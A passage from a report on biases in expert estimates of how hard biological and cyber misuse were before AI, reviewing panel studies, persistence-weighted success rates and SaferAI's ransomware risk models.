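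*The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) comes closer to studying practical skill. Experts, people with intermediate experience and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe as learning the basics of a telephone headset. The people with more expertise predicted worse. In a second study, Hinds manipulated how much expertise people had and again found that more expertise led to worse predictions. People tended to underestimate the novices' difficulties, and techniques meant to correct this didn't work. Of all these experiments, this one bears most directly on barrier estimates. However, it concerns everyday equipment that novices could learn to use in one sitting, and a task that takes months might produce different errors.

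Regular contact with beginners doesn't prevent these misjudgments either. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites studies in which teachers of various subjects and age groups consistently overestimated what their students knew.

### Expertise inflation

Many people suspect specialists of the opposite error, expertise inflation, which means overstating how much expertise a task requires, often because their own training was long. A virologist who spent six years on a doctorate may assume that a task needs most of that training. The virologist has seen that the training was enough but has rarely seen anyone try the task without it, and so has little evidence of which parts were necessary.

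This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The nearest is probably *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (2003), in which Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino asked trainee teachers to judge how hard various algebra problems were for students. Trainees with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students had to master equations before they could solve problems in words, but students often did better on the problems in words. These trainees had wrongly assumed that students needed the formal method they themselves knew. Experts on a harmful task could make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that someone has to understand the theory to follow a procedure. But the study is about which problems students find harder than others, so it doesn't show that experts overstate the difficulty of a whole task.

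Expertise inflation, in which experts overestimate how much understanding beginners need, is easy to confuse with experts overstating their own competence, for which the evidence is better. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), which shares its main title with Hinds's paper, found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things in their field. When they had to write out full explanations, the gaps in their understanding surprised them. More educated people judged themselves accurately on general topics but not on the subject they had studied most. These results don't support expertise inflation, because experts can overrate their own understanding without thinking that beginners need to match it.

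Beginners can overstate a barrier. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, found that people who had just tried a product that takes skill to use underestimated how quickly they would improve. In an earlier dissertation, Billeter (2008) called this the "all-thumbs effect". People were overconfident when they understood a new task only in principle, but underconfident straight after their first try. An expert who remembers a disastrous first week could also overstate the difficulty, forgetting how much easier the second month was, while one who has forgotten the first week would understate it.

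Hinds's experiments are better evidence than any for expertise inflation, so we should expect by default that experts make tasks look too easy. That expectation is weak for long and specialised work. Virologists' forecasts of how novices would do in a laboratory trial are a more direct test.

### The planning fallacy

People often expect to finish their own work sooner than they do, even when they know similar work ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5. That average leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. When students assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 49 days, and fewer than half finished by then.

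Students who expected to take longer still tended to do so, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. An expert panel could likewise be right about which of two tasks was harder but wrong about how long both took. Its estimates would then be accurate enough to rank dangers but not to calculate uplift.

The planning fallacy makes the barrier look too low to experts who imagine doing the task themselves. In another of the studies, observers made the opposite error about other people, overestimating how long they would take and relying more on their past performance. This seems to conflict with Hinds, whose experts were too optimistic about novices. The results probably differ because a completion date depends on delays and competing commitments as well as on skill. Observers expected others to put work off, while Hinds's experts had to imagine not knowing how to do the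 task.

The bias also depends on the task. *Exploring the time prediction process* used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. People consistently overestimated how long the simple three-disk version would take. Those with some experience of the puzzle were more accurate.

### Anchors and linked steps

Anchoring is people's tendency to start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Fischhoff suggests that hindsight bias may work similarly, with people starting from 100% because the event happened and adjusting down too little.

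Anchoring can push a barrier estimate up or down. The organisers of one cyber panel showed the experts a 25% baseline. If experts see a figure like that before answering, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

Analysts also err when they multiply the probabilities of steps as though the steps were independent. Suppose a task has five steps. Half of beginners are careful and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and complete each step 10% of the time. An expert who considers each step separately would correctly give the average beginner a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the five figures gives a success rate of 3%, but the true rate is 30%, because the careful half completes all five steps 59% of the time and the careless half almost never does.

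Asking what share of the people who completed the earlier steps would complete each step avoids the error. In this example the answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to the correct 30%. The second figure is much higher than the first because most of the careless beginners have already dropped out.

Treating steps as independent usually makes a task look harder than it is, since a person who is good at one step tends to be good at the next. But it can make a task look easier when the steps share a deadline, because a beginner who is slow on the first step has less time for the rest. Leaving out alternative routes also makes a task look harder than it is. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is almost 9%.

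Even when the analyst handles the links correctly, small errors build up over a long chain. Few experts could confidently tell a conditional probability of 80% from one of 90%, but the choice greatly changes the result over 17 steps, the number in the US bioterrorism assessment of 2006. The overall chance is about 2% if each step has a conditional probability of 80%, and about 17% if each has 90%.

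### Who joins a panel and what they stand to gain

Organisers tend to recruit the people who know most about a task, which the experiments suggest can be a mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 53 people to tie their pay to someone predicting how fast others would solve a puzzle, and 33 chose a predictor who knew the solution over one who didn't. On average, the predictors who knew the solution expected the puzzle to take 216 seconds, and the others expected 281. The actual average was 422 seconds, counting people who gave up at the ten-minute limit. The pay scheme rewarded cautious guesses, so the gap between the two groups of predictors matters more than how far either was from the actual average.

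Experts who take part may also differ from those who refuse. In the Lugar survey, 47 of the 132 specialists approached gave no estimates. If those 47 had answered and averaged 5% for major biological terrorism within five years, the mean would have been about 14% instead of 19.7%. Nobody knows what they would have said. People who think a danger is exaggerated may be less willing to spend a day estimating it, but busy practitioners may refuse for unrelated reasons.

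Some participants benefit from a particular answer. An AI company benefits if a task was already easy, because its model then adds little, while someone campaigning for stricter AI rules benefits if it was hard. A specialist seeking money for general defences may want the threat to look easy with or without AI. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately give low estimates to win approval, but none of these experiments measured such incentives among misuse experts.

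Self-interest can bias people's accounts even when they don't intend to distort anything. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went wrong tend to say they could not have foreseen it, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. After a computer break-in, the victim's security staff therefore have a motive to describe the attackers as unusually skilled, and outside commentators have a motive to call the attack basic.

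### Evidence for the remedies

The table lists the main sources of error and a remedy for each. Some of these remedies have little or no experimental support.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimated barrier | Evidence for the error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Lower after a known success, higher after a known failure | Two meta-analyses; mixed replications of the 1975 experiments | Explain how the outcome could have been different |
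| Curse of knowledge | Usually lower | Several experiments, mostly on short tasks | Include people with intermediate experience |
| Expertise inflation | Higher | Little direct evidence | Ask which parts of the training the task needs |
| Planning fallacy | Lower when experts picture themselves, often higher when they judge others' delays | Several studies of everyday tasks | Start from recorded times for similar tasks |
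| Anchoring | Towards the number shown | Well-known laboratory experiments | Collect private estimates before showing any figure |
| Treating linked steps as independent | Usually higher | Arithmetic | Ask about each step given success at the earlier ones |
| Panel selection and interests | Either way | Mostly indirect | Recruit people with opposing interests and report how many refused |

Asking experts how hard a task was for a specific kind of person makes sure they are answering the same question, but it doesn't remove hindsight bias. In his third experiment, Fischhoff told students whose answers to guess and reminded them that those people didn't know the outcome. Their guesses still shifted toward the known outcome nearly as much as in the earlier experiments.

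Breaking a task into parts can expose a missing step, but more detail doesn't necessarily make an estimate more realistic. The forum post *Planning Fallacy* recounts an experiment by Buehler and colleagues on Christmas shopping. People who planned where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

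Recalling their own first attempts may not free experts from the curse of knowledge. According to a blog post by the training company OpenSesame, Hinds asked experts to think back to how long they had taken to learn, and also gave them a list of common beginners' problems, but neither helped. In one of the studies by Buehler and colleagues, the optimistic bias did disappear when people connected their past experiences to the prediction they were making. However, those people were predicting their own work from similar past tasks, while an expert has to reconstruct what it was like to be a beginner years ago. Dated notebooks or training records would be more reliable than memory.

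According to Roese and Vohs, considering the opposite is the best-supported way to reduce hindsight bias. In one experiment, doctors who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less of the bias, though it didn't disappear. The method can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives, because they take the difficulty of coming up with more as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Asking for two or three works best. In the 2004 meta-analysis, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias didn't have smaller effects than other studies, but that comparison combined many techniques and could hide one that works.

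Training may improve judgment more generally. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) found in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* that a single session with an educational game improved graduate students' later decisions in a business case. The training targeted confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already believe, so the result doesn't show that experts can learn to judge how hard a task is for novices.

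**Feedback** has had mixed results. It made no difference to the students who knew the companies' earnings. In a later experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people repeatedly chose between informed and uninformed predictors, and from the third round they found out how many people had spotted the difference. The share who paid extra for an informed predictor fell from 32% in that round to 19% in the sixth. They had learned whose estimates to trust, which is a different skill from making a good estimate. Misuse panels could get similar feedback from novices' results on proxy tasks.

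**Mixed panels** have some indirect support. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate experience may predict novices' performance more accurately than experts do, so a panel could include recent trainees alongside senior practitioners. But averaging their answers cancels errors only if some members guess too high and others too low. In the picture experiment, both the informed and the uninformed students guessed too high. A panel drawn equally from the two groups would have averaged 44%, which is further from the true figure of 20% than the uninformed students' own estimate of 30%.

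## Expert panels on biological misuse

Three publications give numerical estimates of how much skill biological misuse required before AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, consulted 12 experts for an assessment it published in 2024. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, published a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Luca Righetti drew on both in a 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance.

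Each exercise provides an estimate of how likely a person is to succeed at the laboratory part of a harmful task. The estimates for novices are compatible with one another. Those for trained biologists range from 11% to 75%, but much, and perhaps all, of that gap arises because the experts answered different questions.

### Who gave the estimates

Righetti found only one explicit estimate in the literature, in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's assessment by Rose and colleagues. According to Righetti, its experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and "highly skilled individuals" a 55–75% chance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adopts the same categories and describes highly skilled individuals as people with post-doctoral expertise in a specific field and limited access to facilities, who act alone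 or in small teams.

These ranges probably come from a standard scale that British intelligence analysts use to tie verbal phrases to probabilities, not from the spread of the experts' answers. In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "remote chance" means up to about 5%, and "likely or probable" means about 55% to 75%. Both of the 2024 ranges match a band on this scale exactly, and Righetti describes the novices' chance as "remote", so the panel most likely chose phrases rather than numbers. If so, the published ranges don't show how far the 12 experts disagreed. An expert who thought one novice in 10,000 would succeed and an expert who thought one in 20 would could both have picked "remote chance".

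*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts and a group of superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The panel was broader than the 2024 one, and respondents gave numbers, so the organisers could report medians and spread.

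The survey's main question was about the yearly risk of an epidemic. Respondents also estimated how long would-be attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of effort. Righetti used those answers to calculate success rates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"). Righetti treats the science graduates as equivalent to the 2024 panel's novices.

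| Source | Basis | Novices or science graduates | Highly skilled people or biology PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | Judgement of 12 experts | 0–5% | 55–75% |
| Williams and colleagues | Experts' median answers, which Righetti weighted by persistence | about 1% | about 11% |
| Righetti | One author's overall judgement, with a 90% range | 1% (0.1–4%) | 20% (5–50%) |

Righetti's figures assume that the person already has a working laboratory and all the equipment, and that the police don't intervene. Like a controlled laboratory trial, they therefore cover the skill a task requires, separately from the money and secrecy. Righetti also used a single reference task, because interviewees roughly agreed on which tasks were harder but disagreed sharply about how much harder. The figures describe the situation before AI reaches certain thresholds, which isn't quite the same as a world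 without AI, because a science graduate could already ask a chatbot for help in early 2025.

"Science graduates" also covers people with very different training, such as civil engineers and microbiologists. If a tenth of them had relevant training and an 8% chance of success, while the rest had a 0.2% chance, the average would be about 1%, which is far from either group's actual chance.

### Weighting success by persistence

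Most people who set out to do something difficult give up. A success rate for everyone who starts is therefore much lower than a success rate for people who keep going for a year. Righetti combined the survey's two sets of answers as follows:

overall success = Σ (share of people who stop after t months) × (success rate with t months of effort)

The published medians for science graduates are enough for a rough version of the sum.

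| Effort | Share of people willing to try for at least this long | Chance of success with this much effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 0.8% |
| 6 months | 15% | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 5% | 7% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 science graduates who all intend to complete the task, 350 are still trying after three months, 150 after six months, and 50 after a year. The 200 who stop between three and six months have a success rate of 0.8%, which gives 1.6 successes. The 100 who stop between six months and a year produce 3.5 successes, and so do the 50 who last at least a year. The 650 who give up within three months count as failures, so the total is 8.6 successes per 1,000 people, or about 0.9%.

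Righetti's own breakdown uses finer data and comes to about 1%. It attributes 63% of the successes to people who put in at least a year and 85% to people who put in at least six months, compared with 41% and 81% in the rough sum. The rough sum understates the contribution of the most persistent people because it gives someone who works for two years the same 7% chance of success as someone who stops after one.

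The same experts' answers thus support a baseline of 0.9% for everyone who starts, or 7% for people who work for a year. The lower figure is more useful for estimating how many attacks to expect. But a pre-AI skill barrier is defined for a stated amount of time, so the 7% figure is closer to what the term means. Comparing a year-long trial of novices using AI with the 0.9% figure would suggest an eightfold uplift even if the AI had not helped.

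A weighted success rate also changes when people become more or less determined. If a chatbot's encouragement kept discouraged novices working longer, their overall success rate would rise even if the advice didn't improve anyone's technique. That would be a real effect of AI, but a comparison at a fixed deadline wouldn't measure it.

Righetti also concludes from the weighting that AI could not raise the overall rate by much unless it helped the people who now give up after three to six months, because there are so many more of them. Using the survey medians, if AI gave everyone who lasted three months the 7% chance of success that currently takes a year, the overall rate would rise from 0.9% to about 2.5%. The number of successes would less than triple, even though the work would be four times as fast for those who finish, because 65% of people would still leave before three months.

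To add to the survey's evidence on how long people would persist, Rose Hadshar compiled a database for Righetti of how long past terrorist and criminal plots seem to have taken to plan. Between 5% and 45% of the plotters persisted for at least a year, depending on the set of cases, compared with the survey median of 5%. Righetti suggests that people might give up sooner on a biological weapon because it is so difficult. As a further check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions, gym memberships and online courses. Righetti admits that these are odd comparisons for terrorism, but there is plenty of data on them.

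For the GovAI report, Righetti assumed that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who try for at least one month, about 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. With these shares, the rough sum for graduates is about 1.0%. The low ends of Righetti's ranges for persistence give 0.4%, and the high ends give 2.6%. Uncertainty about persistence can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about six, even if the assumed difficulty of the laboratory work stays the same.

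### Why the figures for trained biologists differ

The 11% that Righetti derived for biology PhDs is much lower than the 2024 panel's 55–75% for highly skilled people. This may be partly because the 11% covers all PhDs, including those who would give up, and the survey respondents expected experts and non-experts to persist for similar lengths of time.

Suppose a trained biologist who keeps going has a 65% chance of success, the middle of the 2024 range. If success takes at least three months, only the 35% who last that long have a chance, and the overall rate is 23%. If it takes six months, the overall rate is 10%. The 11% figure lies between these two rates, so the two sets of experts could have rated trained biologists' skill the same. But if PhDs need much less than three months, persistence explains less of the gap, and the survey respondents must have rated the PhDs' skill lower.

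The two groups also differ in expertise. A person with post-doctoral expertise in the right field should do better than the average holder of a biology doctorate, who may have worked on something unrelated. Some specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even someone with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality. Expertise and persistence together could easily account for the whole difference.

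The estimates for novices show no similar conflict, because the 2024 range is wide enough to include both the weighted 1% and the 3.5% that the survey respondents gave graduates who work for six months.

The exercises agree more closely on the ratio between the groups' chances of success than on the chances themselves. The highly skilled were at least 11 times as likely to succeed as novices in the 2024 panel's answers (55% against 5%), about 11 times as likely in the survey-derived figures and 20 times as likely in Righetti's. This fits Ezell and von Winterfeldt's remark that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

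### How Righetti arrived at 1% and 20%

Righetti did not apply a formula to the earlier estimates, and calls the result a plausible best guess. The 1% estimate for graduates follows the survey. The 20% estimate for PhDs is a compromise between 11% and 55–75%, and this is the weakest step. If the low figure averages over people who mostly give up and the high figure describes people who carry on, the overall rate would probably be closer to 11%, and a determined specialist's chance would probably be well above 20%. The 5–50% range covers most of these possibilities, but it doesn't reach the 2024 panel's figures.

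Righetti also tried to estimate the success rate from error rates in other work. A standard method for predicting human error assigns a 2% failure rate to routine, practised actions. If a task consists of 100 such actions and one mistake ruins it, an expert succeeds 13% of the time. A non-expert who makes four times as many errors succeeds only 0.02% of the time. Other comparisons for non-experts, including beginners' ultrasound examinations and the accident rates of new glider pilots, gave upper limits between 20% and 85%. The results vary so widely that they can hardly confirm or refute anything, and Righetti presents the exercise only as a sanity check. Righetti points out that the 100-action calculation is biased towards failure because it treats every action as independent. It also leaves people no chance to notice a mistake and start again.

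The choice matters because there are so many graduates. Righetti estimates that about 20 million science graduates and 150,000 laboratory-biology PhDs worldwide could afford to try. At success rates of 1% for graduates and 20% for PhDs, 200,000 graduates and 30,000 PhDs would be capable. Righetti's range for graduates puts the first number between 20,000 and 800,000. Hardly any of these people would ever want to cause an epidemic, but a small error in the novice baseline changes the number of capable people far more than a large error in the PhD figure.

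Righetti converts success rates into a risk by multiplying them by estimates of how many people would try, how many would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory and how likely an attack would be to cause an epidemic. This gives a 0.15% chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, helps PhDs and improves attackers' planning, which together raise the yearly risk to about 1%. The ten-point gain for graduates is an elevenfold increase on a 1% baseline, but it would be 3.5-fold if their true baseline were 4% and about a hundredfold if it were 0.1%.

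### How far the experts disagreed

The medians don't show how much the experts disagreed. The survey respondents' estimates of laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude, even after Righetti set aside the most extreme answers. Opinions in the interviews ranged between two extremes: that most PhDs would struggle, and that most novices could manage with online resources and courses.

The specialists disagreed partly about tacit knowledge, but some of them may also have had different people in mind. Those who considered the task hard pointed out that new students need months to learn laboratory procedures, even under supervision. Those who considered it easier replied that talent varies greatly and that some people learn very fast. Both claims can be true, and a supervisor may never have met one of the fast learners. If one graduate in 100 can succeed, a supervisor who has trained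 20 students has only an 18% chance of having trained one who could. Supervisors can therefore judge the typical beginner well from personal experience, but not the rare exceptions who account for nearly all successes when the success rate is 1%.

Public statements show the same divide. Righetti cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who suggested to the US Congress in 2022 that more than 5% of people with a life-science doctorate might have the necessary skills. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that far fewer did, and said she had spent half a PhD on one attempt at comparable work. Righetti's range for PhDs starts at Esvelt's 5%, so a sceptic might reasonably want it to extend lower.

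Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400. Each reviewer read a draft that included Righetti's reasoning, gave a low and a high value for every quantity, saw what those values implied and then gave a final judgement, which could differ from the model's result. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. In some cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

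The reviewers' median for the yearly risk from a lone attacker was 0.1%, close to Righetti's 0.15%. The reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers first, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems. Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them and points to the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen the numbers. But the survey and the review aren't independent. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in it. The similar figures for novices in the three publications are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

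### The risk of an epidemic

In the survey's best-known result, the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then considered 13 possible advances in AI. For several of these, including AI that matched a top team of virologists on a written test, the median estimate rose to about 1.5%.

A fivefold increase in risk is not enough to show how large the skill barrier is, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and on what happens after the laboratory work, and a human-caused epidemic could be accidental. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a specified virology task. That would be roughly a fiftyfold uplift from a baseline of about 1%, but the experts' median estimate of the risk rose only to 1.25%, about four times the original figure. They may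 have thought that lack of skill was one of several things preventing such epidemics. With a set of safeguards in place, their estimate fell back to 0.4%.

The estimates for the two scenarios also seem inconsistent. The experts gave a higher risk for AI that does well on a written test than for AI that has already enabled half of non-experts to do the work, even though the test result is weaker evidence of danger. They may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would be powerful in other ways too. Or people may be unable to distinguish 1.25% from 1.5% when thinking about such rare events.

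The Forecasting Research Institute later convened another panel, mainly to forecast the results of a laboratory trial. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median estimate of the panel's 77 members for 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range, which is another indication of how uncertain these figures are.

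### The misjudged date

The survey respondents greatly underestimated how soon AI would do so well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix problems in virology experiments. The median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030, and most experts expected the advances in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team.

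The panel's error of at least five years is a reason to doubt its dates for AI. It doesn't show that respondents are unreliable about novices, and it leaves the 0.8%, 3.5% and 7% untested. The forecast was about how fast AI would improve. The virologists' scores supplied the human standard, so respondents didn't have to estimate how well people do on the test. Someone could know how many graduates would succeed after six months in a laboratory and still be unable to predict when an AI would pass the test.

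AI's ability to answer questions that virologists consider obscure gives little reason to raise the novices' baseline. Righetti mentions an argument that if AI can answer such questions, the information can't have been so obscure in the first place. AI's success does suggest that someone had written much of it down, but a model trained on a vast collection of text can draw on details that a novice in 2021 would have had to find, recognise as relevant and apply by hand.

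The mistake affects how to read the 0.3%. Respondents gave it as their forecast for 2028 with whatever AI they expected by then, and most expected the dangerous capabilities to arrive later. It is therefore close to, but not the same as, an estimate of the risk without those capabilities. For example, if an expert forecast 0.3% overall and saw a 10% chance of a capability that would raise the risk to 1.5%, their estimate of the risk without it would be about 0.17%.

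Taken literally, the experts' conditional answers also imply that they should have raised their forecasts to about 1.5% once they learned of o3's result. The later panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute convened after that result, still had a median of 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because some members were different, but it is a reason for caution about using an expert's answer to "what if AI could do this?" to measure how much risk the old barrier had been preventing.

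## Expert panels on cyberattacks

Criminals attack companies' computer systems every day, so researchers estimating the difficulty of cyberattacks have far more records to draw on than those studying biological misuse. But the records mostly cover successful attacks, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts. Researchers have filled this gap with published statistics and their own assumptions. They have mostly used expert panels to estimate how much AI changes the result.

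### Nine models and the source of their baselines

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack for SaferAI. The attackers range from a lone amateur committing fraud (OC1 on RAND's scale) to a leading state's spies (OC5). In between are data theft, sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each model multiplies the four quantities in SaferAI's general method:

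yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes closest to measuring a pre-AI skill barrier. To estimate it, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of 14 kinds of step, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. They treated each step's chance of success as conditional on the previous step having worked.

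For the baseline, the modellers collected figures from security companies, government agencies, the police and the press, and generalised from past cases. One cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model, and the modellers usually accepted any changes the expert suggested. To estimate the effect of AI, they ran a Delphi study with nine experts, following the IDEA protocol. The study covered only one of the nine scenarios, in which a ten-person criminal group (OC3) uses ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees.

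| Scenario | Baseline without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against smaller firms | Published data and past cases, one expert reviewer | Nine experts, two rounds with a discussion between them |
| The other eight | Published data and past cases, one expert reviewer for each | Language models playing experts, one human checking the answers |

The baseline thus received less structured elicitation than the uplift. This is harder to justify because Murray and colleagues describe the published data as sparse and often contradictory. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes. Victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they have noticed. Expert review is a limited safeguard, because reviewers who are given a finished model may be anchored by its numbers. The modellers suggest that several experts could instead build their own models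 and then try to agree, which would take more resources.

Sources also define an attack differently. One count put ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. SaferAI's modellers assume that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, so each would have made roughly 160,000 attempts that year. The count probably includes every automated scan or email. The modellers start counting only when a group tries to break into a specific system it has chosen, and their estimates come to dozens of attempts per person.

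The baseline also isn't entirely free of AI. Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest of their test problems. They argue that most of their data predate widespread use of AI by attackers, although some of the figures come from reports on 2024 and 2025. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to get worse. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, they warn that attackers will use AI in ways outsiders can't see, and that eventually the only way to get a baseline may be to recruit people to work without AI. Several of them work at SaferAI, so they are partly criticizing their own methods.

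### How many attacks a group can attempt

The ransomware model includes a rare published estimate of how much work an attack takes without AI. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days

The modellers rounded this up to five person-days per attempt. If six of the group's ten members work on attacks and the other four maintain tools and equipment, the group has 30 person-days a week for attacks, enough for six attempts. The modellers thought the group could hardly manage that many, since its members would often have to wait for each other, so they halved the figure to three a week, or about 150 a year.

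None of these inputs is a measurement, and changing one of them can move the result a long way.

| Assumption changed | Attempts a year |
|---|---|
| None | about 156, which the modellers round to 150 |
| Average effort stays at 4.25 days | 184 |
| Eight people work on attacks | 208 |
| The longest attempts take 20 days | 116 |
| No halving for poor coordination | 312 |

The halving matters most in this table, and it is based only on the modellers' sense of what a small group can manage. The split between quick failures and long attempts is also a guess.

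The modellers treated 150 as a realistic ceiling, but after two other calculations they settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. For the first, they took police and industry records to show three or four successful attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a ten-person group would make about 350 attempts a year. For the second, they assumed that a group needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated, which gave 400.

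The figure of 350 attempts a year has another problem. Some of the records count "affiliates", who carry out attacks using software from a larger criminal operation, and elsewhere the study treats an affiliate as the whole ten-person group. If an affiliate is a whole group, each group has three or four successes a year and makes only about 35 attempts. The true number of attempts may well be between 35 and 350, because affiliates range from individuals to large groups.

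Both of these calculations also assume a 10% success rate, but the model's later estimate is 6.4%. At 6.4%, the 350 becomes about 550 and the 400 becomes 625, both above the top of the stated range. The figures for attempts and success depend on each other, but the modellers didn't reconcile them.

### A 6.4% chance of success

The 6.4% is the product of the estimated success probabilities of nine steps, each with a most likely value between 50% and 90%. It covers only the technical part of the attack. The modellers assume that 30% of victims pay, so the group gets paid in about 2% of its attempts.

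The overall chance is the product of nine estimates, so small errors in the same direction compound. If the true chance at every step were a tenth lower than the estimate, the overall chance would be 2.5%. Using the low end of the modellers' range for every step gives 0.1%, and using the high end gives 43%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme if the errors are unrelated. But they may be related, because one reviewer checked the whole model, and someone who overrates small firms' defences at one step will probably do so at the next.

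Multiplying the four main estimates gives a yearly loss of about $102 million:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million

With 75 attempts the loss would be $38 million, and with 500 it would be $256 million. The number of groups is even less certain. The modellers started with about 700 affiliates and multiplied by a series of rough shares to get an estimate of ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

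As a check, they compared the ransoms their model implies with a published estimate of actual payments. Scaled up to all 3,000 people, the model gives about $600 million a year, fairly close to the estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the model's total, but it can't confirm the success rate, because ransom payments don't show how many attacks failed. A group that made 400 attempts with a 3.2% chance of success would collect as much as one that made 200 with a 6.4% chance.

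### Where the nine experts disagreed

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join the Delphi study, and nine accepted. The experts saw test problems of increasing difficulty and estimated how each part of the ransomware model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve them. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revised them after a discussion. The modellers skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

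The experts disagreed much more about counts and damages than about probabilities. This is partly because an expert who thinks AI is very useful can raise a 70% chance to 100% at most, but can multiply the number of attackers by ten. Disagreement about counts and damages also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The smaller differences in probability still matter, because they multiply across the steps of an attack.

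The discussion also showed that skill may not be the main barrier. Some experts argued that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is getting an established criminal operation to accept you, which may require a large deposit. Others thought newcomers could work alone, at least in countries with weak law enforcement, but critics replied that victims pay criminals whose threats they have reason to believe. Experts also disagreed about whether groups that could attack more often would want to, given the risk of attracting the police. A model that counts only technical steps would miss these obstacles, which is one reason to estimate the number of attackers separately.

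The modellers also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group, by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with how far their best guesses were from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. These results don't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

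### The pilot's 25% baseline

In an earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts about one part of an attack on a large company, the creation and use of malicious software by a criminal group. They gave the experts a baseline, a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study that was not yet published.

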